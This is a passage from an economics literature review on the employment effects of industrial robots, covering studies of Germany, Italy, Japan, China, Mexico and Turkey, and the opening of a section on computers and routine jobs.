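Part of this gain may reflect how jobs are classified. If a factory replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, the statistics show a lost factory job and a new service job, even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues note that outsourcing increased in Germany and that automation may have accelerated it. Such outsourcing would exaggerate both the factory loss and the service gain but leave total employment unchanged.

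Nearly 30% of the service gain consists of people who had worked in another region in 1994. Their arrival raises employment in the exposed county, but not necessarily in Germany as a whole.

### Unions and the contrast with the United States

The factory losses were larger where unions were weaker. Dauth and colleagues used a 1993 household survey to divide the counties into two groups by the share of workers in a union. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing employment by 0.26% in the more unionised group and by 0.75% in the less unionised one. The effect of robots in keeping workers at their original plants was also twice as large in the more unionised group. Dauth and colleagues treat union membership as a sign that existing employees are better protected in general, including by powerful works councils that can negotiate alternatives to mass layoffs.

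The gap between the two groups is about half a percentage point, and its standard error is nearly as large, so it could easily be due to chance. In an online appendix, Dauth and colleagues report a similar gap from regressions without an instrument, but these use the same counties, so they are not an independent test.

Nearly 60% of the gap comes from young people entering manufacturing, who had no job to protect. This is also puzzling if unions mattered because they protected existing workers, since firms that find it hard to dismiss people would normally be more cautious about hiring. The more unionised areas may have had larger or more successful factories, and Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in other ways.

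Unions also cannot directly explain the largest difference between the two countries, which is outside manufacturing. About a third of the 6.5 American jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing, or roughly two jobs, which is close to the German loss of 1.7. (Dauth and colleagues describe the German displacement effect as about half the American one, a larger gap than in these figures.) Most of the other American losses were in construction, shops and personal services. In Germany, employment in construction and consumer services barely changed, and employment in business services grew.

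Job protection could have helped services indirectly, because workers who keep their jobs go on spending. Dauth and colleagues point out that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany. This might explain why German restaurants and builders avoided the losses suffered by those in America, but it does not explain why German firms bought so many more business services. The comparison by union membership covers only manufacturing, so it cannot show whether services did better where workers had more protection.

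### Exports, car towns and robot makers

The gain in services came almost entirely from robots in the car industry. Dauth and colleagues estimated the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately. The factory losses were about the same for both groups, at 0.44% and 0.47%. But employment outside manufacturing rose by 0.71% for each extra car-industry robot per thousand workers, and by only 0.07% for each extra robot in other industries. The estimated effect of robots outside the car industry on total employment is slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

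Dauth and colleagues suggest that the productivity effect was larger in car-making because German carmakers sell to a large export market. Robots lowered their costs, so they sold more cars and needed more engineering, programming and other outside services. But foreign demand for German cars may have grown for reasons unrelated to robots, and carmakers would have bought more services anyway. As in the United States, the instrument cannot easily separate the two explanations.

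The regressions control for net exports to China and 21 eastern European countries. In the 2017 version, counties whose industries gained more from this trade had clearly faster job growth, but adding the control hardly changed the estimate for robots. The estimate is therefore not missing a large job loss from robots that was offset by gains from this trade. The control does not cover exports to western Europe or the United States, which are also important markets for German cars.

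Controlling for ICT investment made more difference, moving the published estimate for total employment from −0.08% to +0.07%, although neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Counties with more exposure to ICT had slower job growth in the published version, but the 2017 version showed no clear difference, so the German studies are weak evidence on the effect of ICT itself.

In the simplest regressions in the 2017 version, counties more exposed to robots gained jobs, by about 0.24% for each additional robot per thousand workers. These counties also had more young, foreign and highly educated workers, all of which went with faster job growth. Once Dauth and colleagues allowed for these differences, the gain disappeared. They still found no clear effect in either direction when they added more detailed industry shares or dropped the two counties with by far the highest exposure.

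Germany also makes robots, so robots might create some jobs in the German factories that build them. Eight of the world's 20 largest robot makers have their headquarters or major facilities in the country. The 2017 version found no sign of faster job growth in the nine districts that host them. This test is rough because it does not measure how many people the plants employ and it misses suppliers elsewhere. But robot-making is a small industry, and it is unlikely to account for a gain in services that is concentrated around car plants.

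### Italy: similar adjustment, less certain totals

Italy is a useful comparison because its robots are less concentrated in car plants. In 2016, carmakers had more than half of the robots in Germany and in the United States, while metal, plastics and chemical firms had large shares in Italy. *Robots and employment* (Dottori, 2020), a Bank of Italy paper, compared 784 local labour markets between 1991 and 2016, using robot adoption in eight other European countries as the instrument.

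When all areas are weighted equally, one more robot per thousand workers is estimated to raise total employment by 0.02%, with manufacturing employment falling by 2.2% and other employment rising by 0.2%. None of these estimates is statistically significant. The range for total employment is from a 1.3% fall to a 1.4% rise, or from about 13 jobs lost per robot to 14 gained. Weighting areas by size, which is a better guide to the country as a whole, gives an estimated fall of 1.1%, which is also not significant.

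The American local estimate is equivalent to a fall in employment of about 0.65%, well within both Italian ranges. Dottori also found no significant effect on the employment-to-population ratio. Those results exclude a fall as large as the American one if all areas are weighted equally, but not if larger areas are given more weight. The Italian evidence therefore shows no clear loss of jobs, but it does not rule out a substantial one.

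Dottori calculates that robots could account for about a sixth of the decline in Italian manufacturing employment, somewhat less than the 23% in the 2017 version of the German study. The estimate behind the Italian figure is weakly significant in some regressions and not significant in others. Factory losses were concentrated in the areas that started with the most robots, but effects outside manufacturing were also more favourable there. Italy as a whole shows no sign of the gain in services found in Germany. The German gain appeared only with car-industry robots, so it probably owes more to the success of German carmakers than to robots in general.

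The findings for the two countries are much more similar on how workers adjusted. Dottori tracked the careers of people employed in Italian manufacturing in 1993 over the next 23 years. A worker at the 75th percentile of exposure spent about eight more working days a year at the original firm than one at the 25th percentile, which is close to the German figure. Average pay at that firm was about 1% higher. People who left manufacturing worked fewer days and earned less in total than people who left less exposed industries. The Italian records do not include education, so some of these differences may reflect which workers the firms chose to keep.

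These results also do not identify which firms bought robots. Bisio, Cuzzola and colleagues (2023), in *Automation, firm-level employment and industry dynamics*, note that most Italian evidence concerns workers' exposure to robots rather than adoption by individual firms. Dottori suggests that workers may have stayed longer at firms that adopted robots while competitors without them cut jobs, but this cannot be tested with industry-level data.

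In Italy, as in Germany, much of the adjustment fell on people entering the workforce. The share of new Italian workers who started in manufacturing fell from 24.1% in 1993 to 16.2% in 2016, and Dottori attributes about a fifth of the decline to robots. The estimate is similar for people returning to work after a break.

Dottori suggests that Italy resembles Germany because both countries protect existing employees more than the United States does and have larger manufacturing sectors. Job protection plausibly explains why robots affected new workers more than established ones. It explains little about total employment, because a firm that decides not to create a job lowers the total as much as a firm that cuts one.

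### Matching robots to occupations

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some occupations and losses for others. Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues studied this in Italian local labour markets between 2011 and 2018 in *What workers and robots do* (2024). They matched each type of robot to the occupations that do similar work, such as welding robots to welders, whereas the usual measure assumes that everyone in an industry is equally exposed to robots. Under their measure, an accountant at a car plant is not exposed, but some logistics workers are, because industrial robots have spread to logistics too. They used robot adoption in Japan, South Korea and the United States as their instrument.

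The effect depended on the type of work. The share of working-age people employed as robot operators grew more where robot adoption was faster. Each additional percentage point of growth in adoption raised this share by 0.321 points. Robot operators here include people who design, install and maintain robots. Jobs that involve monitoring machinery or mental work also became more common, while jobs that make heavy use of the torso, the work most similar to what a robot arm does, became less common.

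*Stop worrying and love the robot* (2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the growth in robot operators as a reinstatement effect. Caselli and colleagues argue that such opposite changes help explain why the German study and Dottori found no significant average effect. This is plausible, but their estimates do not show whether the gains were large enough to offset the losses. The researchers measure adoption by growth in the robot stock, not by robots per worker, so their figure for operators cannot be converted into jobs per robot and compared with the factory losses.

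## Japan: cheaper robots and more jobs

Local studies of Germany and Italy find no clear effect of robots on total employment, but the best-known study of Japan finds a gain. *Robots and Employment: Evidence from Japan, 1978–2017* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) estimates that employment grew faster in industries where robots became cheaper, and that areas with more robots gained jobs relative to other areas. However, the industry estimate depends heavily on the last five years of data. In the local comparison, population grew almost as much as employment, so the employment-to-population ratio hardly changed.

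### Why the study uses prices

Japanese industry adopted robots at least ten years before industry in any other country. Japan's stock of robots grew rapidly in the 1980s, levelled off in the 1990s and then shrank slightly. Adachi and colleagues attribute the early start to long-term employment and company-wide unions, which let firms move welders to other work instead of dismissing them. One early Kawasaki robot line took over the work of 20 welders across two shifts, according to the company's history.

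This head start rules out the usual instrument, because no other country adopted robots at a similar pace in the same years. Adachi and colleagues used robot prices instead. They digitised an annual survey in which the Japan Robot Association asks robot makers for the number and total value of the robots they shipped to each industry and for each use, such as welding or assembly. Dividing value by number gives an average price for each use, which the IFR data cannot provide. Imports hardly matter, since Japanese makers supplied about 98% or more of the robots sold in the country between 1996 and 2017.

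Welding robots became steadily cheaper over the four decades, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. Industries also use the two in very different proportions. Between 1978 and 1982, makers of cars and other transport machinery spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots and 7% on assembly robots. For makers of electrical machinery, the shares were 3% and 76%. Adachi and colleagues combined the prices and the shares into a robot price for each industry:

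ln(industry's robot price) = sum over uses of (share of the industry's robot spending in 1978–1982 × ln(price of robots for that use))

If the price of welding robots halves and other prices stay the same, the robot price falls by just over a quarter for the transport machinery industry and by 2% for the electrical machinery industry. The study then tests whether employment grew faster in industries whose robot price fell more. This comparison shows the effect of robot prices on employment only if robots became cheaper because of better technology, such as the switch from hydraulic to electric motors, and not because of how well the industries buying them were doing.

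### From prices to jobs

The main regressions cover 13 industries in eight five-year periods and control for workers' age, sex and education, imports, production abroad, and ICT and other intangible capital. A 1% lower robot price went with 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more employment. Dividing one by the other gives

0.44 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 0.28

so 1% more robots meant about 0.28% more employment. All three figures appear in the 2020 working paper. The October 2022 manuscript of the journal article keeps the first two but no longer gives the third. The division is valid only if a lower price affects employment solely by adding robots, and the later manuscript gives a reason to doubt this. It treats a falling price as a sign that robots can also do more tasks, which could change employment even if the number of robots stayed the same.

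The price figures also don't account for improvements in quality. When Adachi and colleagues adjust for quality, a 1% lower price raises employment by only 0.02% to 0.04%, though the effect is still statistically significant. The estimate may be smaller partly because quality-adjusted prices fell further, so each 1% is a smaller share of the total decline. The price data also cover only the robot, not the rest of the installation.

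Even the 0.44% is a relative effect, measured between industries instead of areas. If cheaper cars lead households to spend less on furniture, carmakers hire while furniture makers lay people off, and the regression counts the whole gap between them as a benefit of robots.

### Output, demand and exports

Adachi and colleagues explain the gain by growth in output. In their model, leaving aside changes common to all industries,

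change in employment = (ε − τ) × fall in production cost − work transferred to robots

where ε is the percentage rise in sales when a product becomes 1% cheaper, and τ measures how readily producers use more of a task that has become cheaper in place of other tasks. If robots take over 3% of the work and cut costs by 2%, employment rises only if ε exceeds τ by more than 1.5. Customers must therefore respond strongly to lower prices, and firms must pass their savings on to them.

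A lower robot price alone could not have this effect. If robots make up 1% of an industry's costs, a 1% cut in their price reduces total costs by only 0.01%. Adachi and colleagues therefore argue that robots became more capable as they became cheaper, and that the larger savings came from using them for new tasks, though they do not measure those tasks directly.

Adachi and colleagues' output data, which end in 2012, partly support the explanation. A 1% lower robot price was associated with 0.62% more output by volume. It was also associated with 0.26% lower product prices in a separate Bank of Japan index, but only when they left out electrical machinery. In their own data, the money value of output rose by 0.56%, 0.06 points less than the volume, which implies that prices fell by only about 0.06%. Such a small price cut seems unlikely to have raised sales by 0.62%.

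Adachi and colleagues first suggested, in the working paper and in a 2021 column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, that exports drove the growth. If so, Japan's gain might have been a loss for carmakers and electronics firms abroad. In the later manuscript, exports show no significant change, while sales within Japan rose by 0.83% for each 1% fall in the robot price. This is some evidence against a gain at other countries' expense, although the export estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 0.5%. The regressions also control for imports, so they should mostly exclude jobs that Japan gained by replacing foreign goods at home, but not jobs gained at the expense of other Japanese industries.

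### Testing the industry result

Strong demand could also explain the result. In a boom, robot makers may cut prices because they are producing on a larger scale, just when the industries that buy their robots are hiring. Adachi and colleagues repeated the regression with different prices, industries and years:

| Version | Employment gain from a 1% lower robot price |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 1978–2017 | 0.44% |
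| Prices paid by other industries only | 0.53% |
| Prices of exported robots | 0.41% |
| Without transport and electrical machinery | 0.83% |
| 1983–2017 | 0.41% (weakly significant) |
| 1988–2017 | 0.56% (weakly significant) |
| 1978–2012 | 0.22% (not significant) |
| 1978–2007 | 0.11% (not significant) |
| 1983–2012 | 0.00% (not significant) |

Using the different prices barely changes the estimate. That test is incomplete, because a robot maker that improves its welding robots to win orders from Toyota will probably export the better and cheaper model too. Dropping the two largest buyers is a more convincing test, and it makes the estimate larger.

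The choice of years matters much more. Without the years from 2013 to 2017, the estimate halves and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the 1980s does not make it smaller, so Japan's rapid growth in that decade does not explain the result. This pattern is odd, because the number of robots grew fastest in the 1980s and had long since stopped growing by 2013. Adachi and colleagues conclude that a stable estimate requires a long period.

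The last period also has a data problem. *Automation and the Disappearance of Routine Work in Japan* (Kikuchi, Fujiwara and Shirota, 2023) points out that the figures on ICT and other capital stop in 2012. For 2017, Adachi and colleagues entered a value of one for every industry, which becomes zero in logarithms. This could bias the comparison between industries that had different amounts of capital before. It explains at most part of the result, because leaving out the capital controls still gives a significant gain of 0.27%. But the evidence on output ends in 2012, so it comes from years in which the employment gain is unclear.

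### Local labour markets

Adachi and colleagues also compared Japanese commuting zones over 15-year periods, using the change in robot prices as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers had these effects relative to other areas:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number of people employed | +1.9% |
| Population | +1.8% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | +0.12 points (not significant) |
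| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% |
| Other employment | +0.8% (not significant) |
| Hours per worker | −1.9% |
| Hourly wages | +4.0% |

The 2020 working paper estimated an employment gain of 2.2%. In the United States, the number of people employed fell by 1.7% and the employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.39 points. The 95% range for the change in Japan's ratio, from −0.29 to +0.54 points, excludes a loss that large.

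A gain of 1.9% amounts to about 19 jobs per robot, but most of it probably reflects where people live. The RIETI column compares robots to magnets that keep workers from leaving a region. Someone who stays in a car town instead of taking a job in Osaka adds nothing to national employment. Hours per worker also fell, so total hours worked in the area barely changed despite the rise in employment. The clearest benefit for workers was higher hourly pay.

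Two earlier papers from the same research group fit this reading. *Robot, Employment, and Population* (2019) covered 2002–2017, used German robot adoption as the instrument, and counted only articulated robots, which have human-like jointed arms. Employment rose in the more exposed areas, but population rose more, so the employment-to-population ratio fell. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) used IFR data and found more manufacturing employment where there were more robots, but no clear relationship with total employment.

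### Other evidence from Japanese industry

Kikuchi and colleagues used the same shipment data for 1982–2012, with the price of exported robots as the instrument, and found no clear effect on total employment. One more robot per thousand workers changed the employment-to-population ratio by −0.13 points, with a 95% range from −0.63 to +0.37. Correcting for shared industry shocks narrows the range, which then excludes a loss as large as the American one.

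The mix of jobs changed much more. The share of workers in routine occupations, such as factory and construction work, fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share in professional, managerial, clerical and sales jobs rose by 1.3 points. Most of the shift was among people under 45 and people without a university degree. Manufacturing's share of employment appears to have fallen even though the number of factories rose by about 8%.

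This is hard to reconcile with the 5.9% rise in manufacturing employment that Adachi and colleagues report. Kikuchi and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect strong demand for the industries' products. They adjust their measure of robots for growth in output, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, but get similar results without the adjustment.

Two other studies found effects in opposite directions. Dekle (2020), in *Robots and industrial labor*, followed Japanese industries from 1979 to 2012 and found that robots increased employment. Dekle's instruments do not use robot prices, so the study gives the positive finding some independent support. Ni and Obashi (2020), in *Robotics Technology and Firm-level Employment Adjustment in Japan*, found a negative effect among manufacturing firms with at least 50 workers. They added up the jobs each firm created in its growing divisions and cut in its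 shrinking ones, using American robot deliveries as the instrument. When deliveries to an industry rose by 10%, annual employment growth at its firms fell by about 0.1 percentage points, because they cut more jobs without creating significantly more.

The American delivery figures begin in 2011, so this loss comes from roughly the same years as the gain found by Adachi and colleagues. Both findings could be right if small or new firms, which the survey leaves out, did most of the hiring. Ni and Obashi do not know which firms bought the robots, so some of the job cuts may have been at firms losing orders to automated competitors.

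### Robots in nursing homes

More recent Japanese research looks at elderly care, where employers struggle to find and keep staff. The machines studied include monitoring robots, aids for lifting and moving residents, and robots that help residents move about. Most are not industrial robots by the IFR's definition.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) uses surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, especially care workers on non-regular contracts. Staff spent more of their time on tasks that need human contact, and the homes restrained residents less often and reported fewer pressure sores. However, in a research brief on the study, Lee and colleagues note that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

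An expanding nursing home may buy robots and hire staff at the same time, so these comparisons do not show that robots caused the hiring. In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) address this by using regional differences in robot subsidies as the instrument. They find that robots made staff easier to retain and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The instrument is valid only if regions with generous subsidies did not also help homes hire in other ways.

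Robots may create few jobs in the care sector as a whole, even if each care home that adopts them employs more people. When carers are scarce, a home that becomes a better place to work may fill its vacancies with staff from other homes. Employment in the sector rises only if robots draw people into care work or keep them from leaving, and national employment rises only if those people would otherwise have had no job.

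## China, Mexico and Turkey: robots in emerging economies

China has been the world's largest market for industrial robots since 2013. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, find that Chinese workers in areas where exposure to robots rose faster were less likely to have a job. Studies of whole Chinese cities have produced conflicting results on employment. In Turkey, employment grew faster in districts with more exposure to robots, although established factory workers lost working days. Mexico lost jobs to robots in American factories, which studies of the United States alone do not count.

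### Chinese workers in exposed cities

Giuntella and colleagues used the China Family Panel Studies, a survey in which Peking University interviews the same people every two years. This let them compare each person's situation before and after exposure to robots rose. They followed 7,098 people in 127 cities who in 2010 were aged 16 to 59 and worked for wages outside farming. They based exposure on each city's mix of industries in 2000 and used robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument.

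A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots lowered the chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, or about 7% of the average employment rate. Most of the people left without jobs were looking for work. Unemployment rose by 4.3 points, while the share of people who had left the labour force rose by 1.2 points, which is not quite statistically significant. In the United States, by contrast, about three-quarters of those out of work because of robots had stopped looking.

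People who kept working earned 8% less per hour but worked 8% longer, so their annual earnings did not change significantly. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that these people worked more to make up for lower pay and a greater risk of unemployment. If 7% fewer people each work 8% longer, total hours stay about the same. In Japan, by contrast, more people worked, but for fewer hours each.

The results for pay and hours are less reliable than those for employment. They cover only 2010–2014, because a technical fault left gaps in the 2016 earnings data, and the European instrument is a much weaker predictor of exposure in this smaller sample. When Giuntella and colleagues compare only the first and last years, employment falls by 10 percentage points and hours per worker rise by 5%, which would mean that total hours fall.

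Employment fell most, by 7.2 points, among people with a middle-school education or less. It did not change significantly among those with at least three years of college. It fell by 6.9 points for people aged 45 to 59 and by about 4 points for younger workers, and it fell more for men than for women.

In response, the share of people aged 16 to 24 taking technical or work-related courses rose by 4.2 percentage points. There was no effect on political training, which suggests that people wanted skills and that exposed cities were not just running more courses of every kind. A few older workers retired early, raising the share of early retirees among people aged 45 to 59 by 0.4 percentage points.

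An earlier version of the paper, *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, found that households also borrowed 10% more, with no sign that they cut their consumption or savings. They had about 1% fewer children, but spent 10% more time on their children's education and invested 24% more in after-school activities.

Car towns dominate the American and German estimates, but electronics has the largest weight in the Chinese ones. Giuntella and colleagues find similar results when they leave either cars or electronics out of the exposure measure, and when they control for each city's imports, exports and foreign investment. The trade controls matter because Chinese exports slowed sharply in these years, which could have reduced employment in the same electronics cities.

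The study's main limit is that its sample includes only people who already had wage jobs in 2010, so it can show whether they lost work but not whether others found it. If a factory replaces ten assemblers with robots, then expands and hires twelve young people from the countryside, the study would count the ten losses but none of the twelve gains.

### City totals and the export slowdown

Citywide totals should include those new workers. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019) used such totals for 2000–2016 alongside household survey data and found a large negative effect of robots on employment and wages. The published article relies on the household survey instead of the citywide totals.

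Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, find a gain, but they test only whether places that already had many robots coped better with a slowdown in exports. They studied 296 prefectures (cities with their surrounding counties) between 2010 and 2016, when annual growth in China's manufacturing exports fell from 30% to −7%.

China imported most of its robots at the time, so the study could measure robot use from customs records rather than predict it. The records show how many robots firms in each prefecture imported between 2000 and 2010. Employment data came from official city yearbooks. With exports growing at their average pace, the yearly change in the employment rate was 0.16 percentage points higher in a prefecture at the 75th percentile of robot use than in one at the 25th.

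Firms in prefectures with more robots sold more within China. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that automation helped the firms replace foreign customers with domestic ones. The firms also hired more managers, especially graduates. Employment rose outside manufacturing too, perhaps because growing factories bought more local services.

The estimate of 0.16 points describes places where exports grew slowly and may not hold where they fell, because the average "shock" was still an increase in exports of about $61 a year per working-age resident. The robot data also seem to contain an error. Ma and colleagues report an average of about 15 robots per thousand workers in 2010, which would mean roughly 15 million robots in China, three times the world total in 2025. An error in the units alone would not change a comparison between percentiles, but it is a reason to be cautious about the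 data.

Qi, Zhang and Xu studied migrant workers, the group most likely to be missing from a survey of established employees. They found that robots increased migrants' employment, partly because firms split complex jobs into simpler ones that migrants could do. Robots added jobs rather than drawing migrants away from surrounding areas.

### Why the Chinese results differ

The household survey and the city yearbooks cover different people, which could explain part of the disagreement. Established workers can lose jobs while newcomers gain them, and the evidence on migrants fits that account. Giuntella and colleagues find that exposure did not make people in their survey more likely to move, but this doesn't show how many newcomers arrived. If the yearbooks miss informal workers, a worker's move from an unregistered workshop to a large factory will look like a new job. Ma and colleagues therefore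 also checked their result against census surveys from 2010 and 2015.

The choice of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Giuntella and Wang found losses in city totals as well. The studies also measure robots differently. Giuntella and colleagues follow the rapid increase after 2010, when China installed most of the robots it had by 2016. Ma and colleagues use only robots imported by 2010, so they compare early adopters with other places. Cities whose firms bought robots that early may have had better managers or stronger industries.

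The instrument used by Ma and colleagues does not fully remove this problem. It divides robot installations in other countries among Chinese prefectures according to where firms had imported robots. This is more accurate than dividing them by the mix of jobs, but the instrument then reflects any advantage the early adopters had. The result is the same with import patterns from 2005, but a city that was ahead in 2005 could have had the same advantage.

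The evidence of harm to established, less educated workers is therefore stronger than the evidence on total employment. The gain that Ma and colleagues report is a difference in how well places coped with slower exports, and a city could cope better and still lose jobs to robots overall.

### Mexican jobs and American robots

A robot can also displace workers in another country. Since 1965, Mexico has exempted dedicated export plants, called maquiladoras, from tariffs on imported parts. American firms ship components to these plants for assembly and bring the finished goods back. If robots make assembly cheaper in the United States, firms may bring the work home or never send it abroad. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) estimated how many jobs Mexico lost this way between 1990 and 2015.

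Faber divided the additional American robots among 1,805 Mexican commuting zones:

exposure to foreign robots = sum over industries of (zone's share of Mexico's export jobs in the industry × robots added in the United States × imports from Mexico as a share of US output) ÷ thousands of workers in the zone

Suppose American electronics firms add 10,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 5% of the industry's American output. The formula counts 500 of the robots as competing with Mexican workers. It assigns 100 of those robots to a border town that has a fifth of Mexico's electronics export jobs. If the town has 50,000 workers, its exposure is two robots per thousand workers.

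Faber counts maquiladora jobs in 1990 as the export jobs, so only 251 of the zones have any exposure. American firms might have bought robots because Mexican labour was becoming scarce, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Faber therefore used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument for American adoption, and each American industry's use of imported inputs from all countries as an instrument for its reliance on Mexico.

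One more foreign robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.58 percentage points per decade. Average exposure was 0.30, so the average zone lost 0.17 points per decade, or 0.43 points over 25 years. In a working-age population of about 62 million, that is a loss of 270,000 jobs, slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. Robots in Mexico itself had no clear effect.

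The losses appear only after 2000, when robot numbers began to rise quickly. They were largest for men, people with only primary schooling, and machine operators. Exports fell in the same places. Between 2004 and 2014, a zone with average exposure exported about $1,600 less per worker than it would have with no exposure. In a separate comparison of industries, those with high exposure exported less to the United States, but their exports to other countries did not clearly change. This supports the explanation that American firms moved assembly home, because a general decline in Mexican industry should have reduced exports to all countries.

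The local estimate holds when Faber drops any single industry or compares each zone only with itself across the two periods. Exposed zones were also not already losing jobs between 1970 and 1990, after allowing for their other characteristics. Some people left the exposed zones or did not move there, so the employment ratio understates the fall in the number of jobs.

The national total is much less certain. In an earlier version of *Robots and Reshoring* (2019), Faber estimated a loss of 3.5 percentage points, or about 2 million jobs. That version allocated American robots across Mexico according to all jobs in each industry, including jobs serving Mexican customers. The later version uses only jobs in export plants, which is more sensible, and its estimate is about one-seventh as large.

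Even 270,000 may be too high. Faber multiplied a relative effect by the whole population, assuming that cheaper goods created few jobs elsewhere in Mexico. Faber defends this assumption by noting that such jobs offset only about 10% of the American loss, but that figure matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper. In their published article, the offset is half. If the same were true in Mexico, the total loss would be about 140,000 jobs.

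### What a national count leaves out

A count of American jobs includes work that returns from Mexico but not the jobs lost by the Mexican workers who used to do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots reduced US employment by 420,000 jobs between 1990 and 2014. A loss of 140,000 to 270,000 jobs in Mexico would increase that total by a third to two-thirds. The same problem arises in countries where robots appear to leave employment unchanged. If German carmakers used robots to win export orders, some of the service jobs around their plants may have depended on business that carmakers abroad lost.

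Some of the international effects may be positive. A firm that saves money with robots may produce more and buy more parts from abroad. Faber cites a 2018 study by Erhan Artuc and colleagues, in which rich countries that adopted more robots imported more from developing countries on average, although the United States did not. Ma and colleagues cite research by Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb suggesting that automation can increase offshoring, because firms need more labour for the tasks that robots cannot do.

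Studies of jobs in the exporting countries also disagree. In a 2019 paper on Mexico that Faber discusses, Artuc and colleagues found that American robots reduced exports and some manufacturing employment but not total employment. They measured each area's exposure using its exports in 2004, when robots may already have changed the pattern, whereas Faber used data on plants from 1990. In Brazil, according to another study that Faber cites, foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment by lowering exports of finished goods. But Sharfaei and colleagues, who compared broad sectors across countries, found that robots in rich countries had no effect on employment in China. Mexico was unusually vulnerable because it sends about 80% of its exports to one country and specialises in assembly, so Faber's estimate is a poor guide to what happened elsewhere.

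### Turkey: more jobs, but not for established workers

Aytun, Kılıcaslan and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Employment and Wages*, studied 861 Turkish districts between 2014 and 2021. They combined IFR data with government records that link employees to their employers, and used robot adoption in eight European countries as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers changed employment as follows, relative to other districts:

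| Employment | All robots | Car-industry robots | Other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +3.3% | +3.6% | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Manufacturing | +7.5% | +7.1% | +12.8% (not significant) |
| Other sectors | +1.6% (weakly significant) | +2.2% | −5.9% (weakly significant) |

The employment-to-population ratio rose by 0.68 points, though this increase is only weakly significant, and average wages showed no clear change. The gains were largest for workers under 35.

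A rise of 3.3% amounts to 33 jobs per robot, too many to be a plausible effect of one machine. More likely, Turkish car plants bought robots as they expanded. The car industry has about half of Turkey's robots, and robots in other industries had no clear effect on total employment. The European instrument can't rule this out because it includes France and Italy, home to Renault and Fiat, which both make cars in Turkey. If these firms automated at home while expanding their Turkish plants, the estimated effect of robots would include jobs that came from the expansion.

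The check for earlier trends is also less reassuring than Aytun and colleagues suggest. They find no statistically significant link between later exposure and job growth in 2010–2014. But for the employment ratio, the estimate for those years is 0.64 points, almost the same as the main result, and it is too imprecise to show whether exposed districts were already doing better.

The results for individual workers are different. Aytun and colleagues followed about 2.8 million people who worked in manufacturing in 2014. Those in industries that added more robots had worked fewer total days by 2021, with nearly all of the loss at their original firm. Few made up for it by working outside manufacturing. Their total earnings still rose, mostly among people who changed occupation. The journal version, *Robots, Employment and Wages* (2026), attributes the extra jobs to expanding firms and workers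 new to the industry.

Robots had the opposite effect in Germany and Italy, where established workers stayed at their firms longer and newcomers found fewer openings. Aytun and colleagues suggest that Turkish employers face fewer legal barriers to dismissing staff. This fits the view that job protection determines which workers automation harms, though a comparison of three countries can't establish it.

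A survey that followed only Turkey's established factory workers would have recorded a loss of work even though total employment in the exposed districts was rising. The losses that Giuntella and colleagues find in China therefore don't necessarily mean that total employment fell there.

### Low wages and missing data

Economists disagree about whether to expect robots to harm employment more in poorer countries. Aytun and colleagues argue that the harm should be smaller, because the first robots in inefficient factories raise productivity a great deal, so firms grow and hire. They draw on a study of Indonesia by Massimiliano Calì and Giorgio Presidente, which found job gains in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model gives a reason to expect more harm, because a robot that replaces a low-paid worker saves little money and so raises productivity only slightly. Giuntella and colleagues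 add that a larger share of workers in developing countries do routine jobs and have little schooling, so they may take longer to learn the skills that robots make more valuable.

The available studies cannot settle this. Turkey had few robots and gained jobs, which fits the argument about inefficient factories, but those gains came almost entirely from the car industry. China's experience is more relevant to most of the world's robots, but the main Chinese studies only cover the years up to 2016. China installed 96,500 robots that year and 354,000 in 2025.

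There is even less evidence for other developing countries, where, as Ma and colleagues note, robots are less common and detailed data are hard to obtain. Faber names India, Bangladesh and Vietnam among the countries that specialised in low-skilled manual work for foreign firms. These countries could lose jobs to robots abroad even if their own factories install few. Many of their workers have no formal contract, so payroll records would miss some of the losses.

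## Computers and the internet: employment in cities and regions

Local studies of computers and the internet rarely find the clear job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for robots. American areas with many routine jobs lost clerical and production work between 1990 and 2007. Their total employment did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but the estimate for computers is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. Places that gained broadband (a fast internet connection) usually gained jobs, but studies differ on whether existing residents found work or newcomers moved in.

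### Routine jobs as a stand-in for computers

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, measured how much of each area's work computers could take over, rather than how many computers the area had. Computing power became far cheaper after 1980, and firms used it to automate routine tasks such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, which follow explicit rules. Areas with many routine jobs had more work for computers to replace, and earlier research by Autor and Dorn had found that these areas did adopt workplace computers faster.

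The measure starts with a 1977 government handbook of occupations, which gives scores for the routine, manual and abstract tasks in each job. From these, Autor and colleagues calculated

routine intensity = ln(routine score) − ln(manual score) − ln(abstract score)

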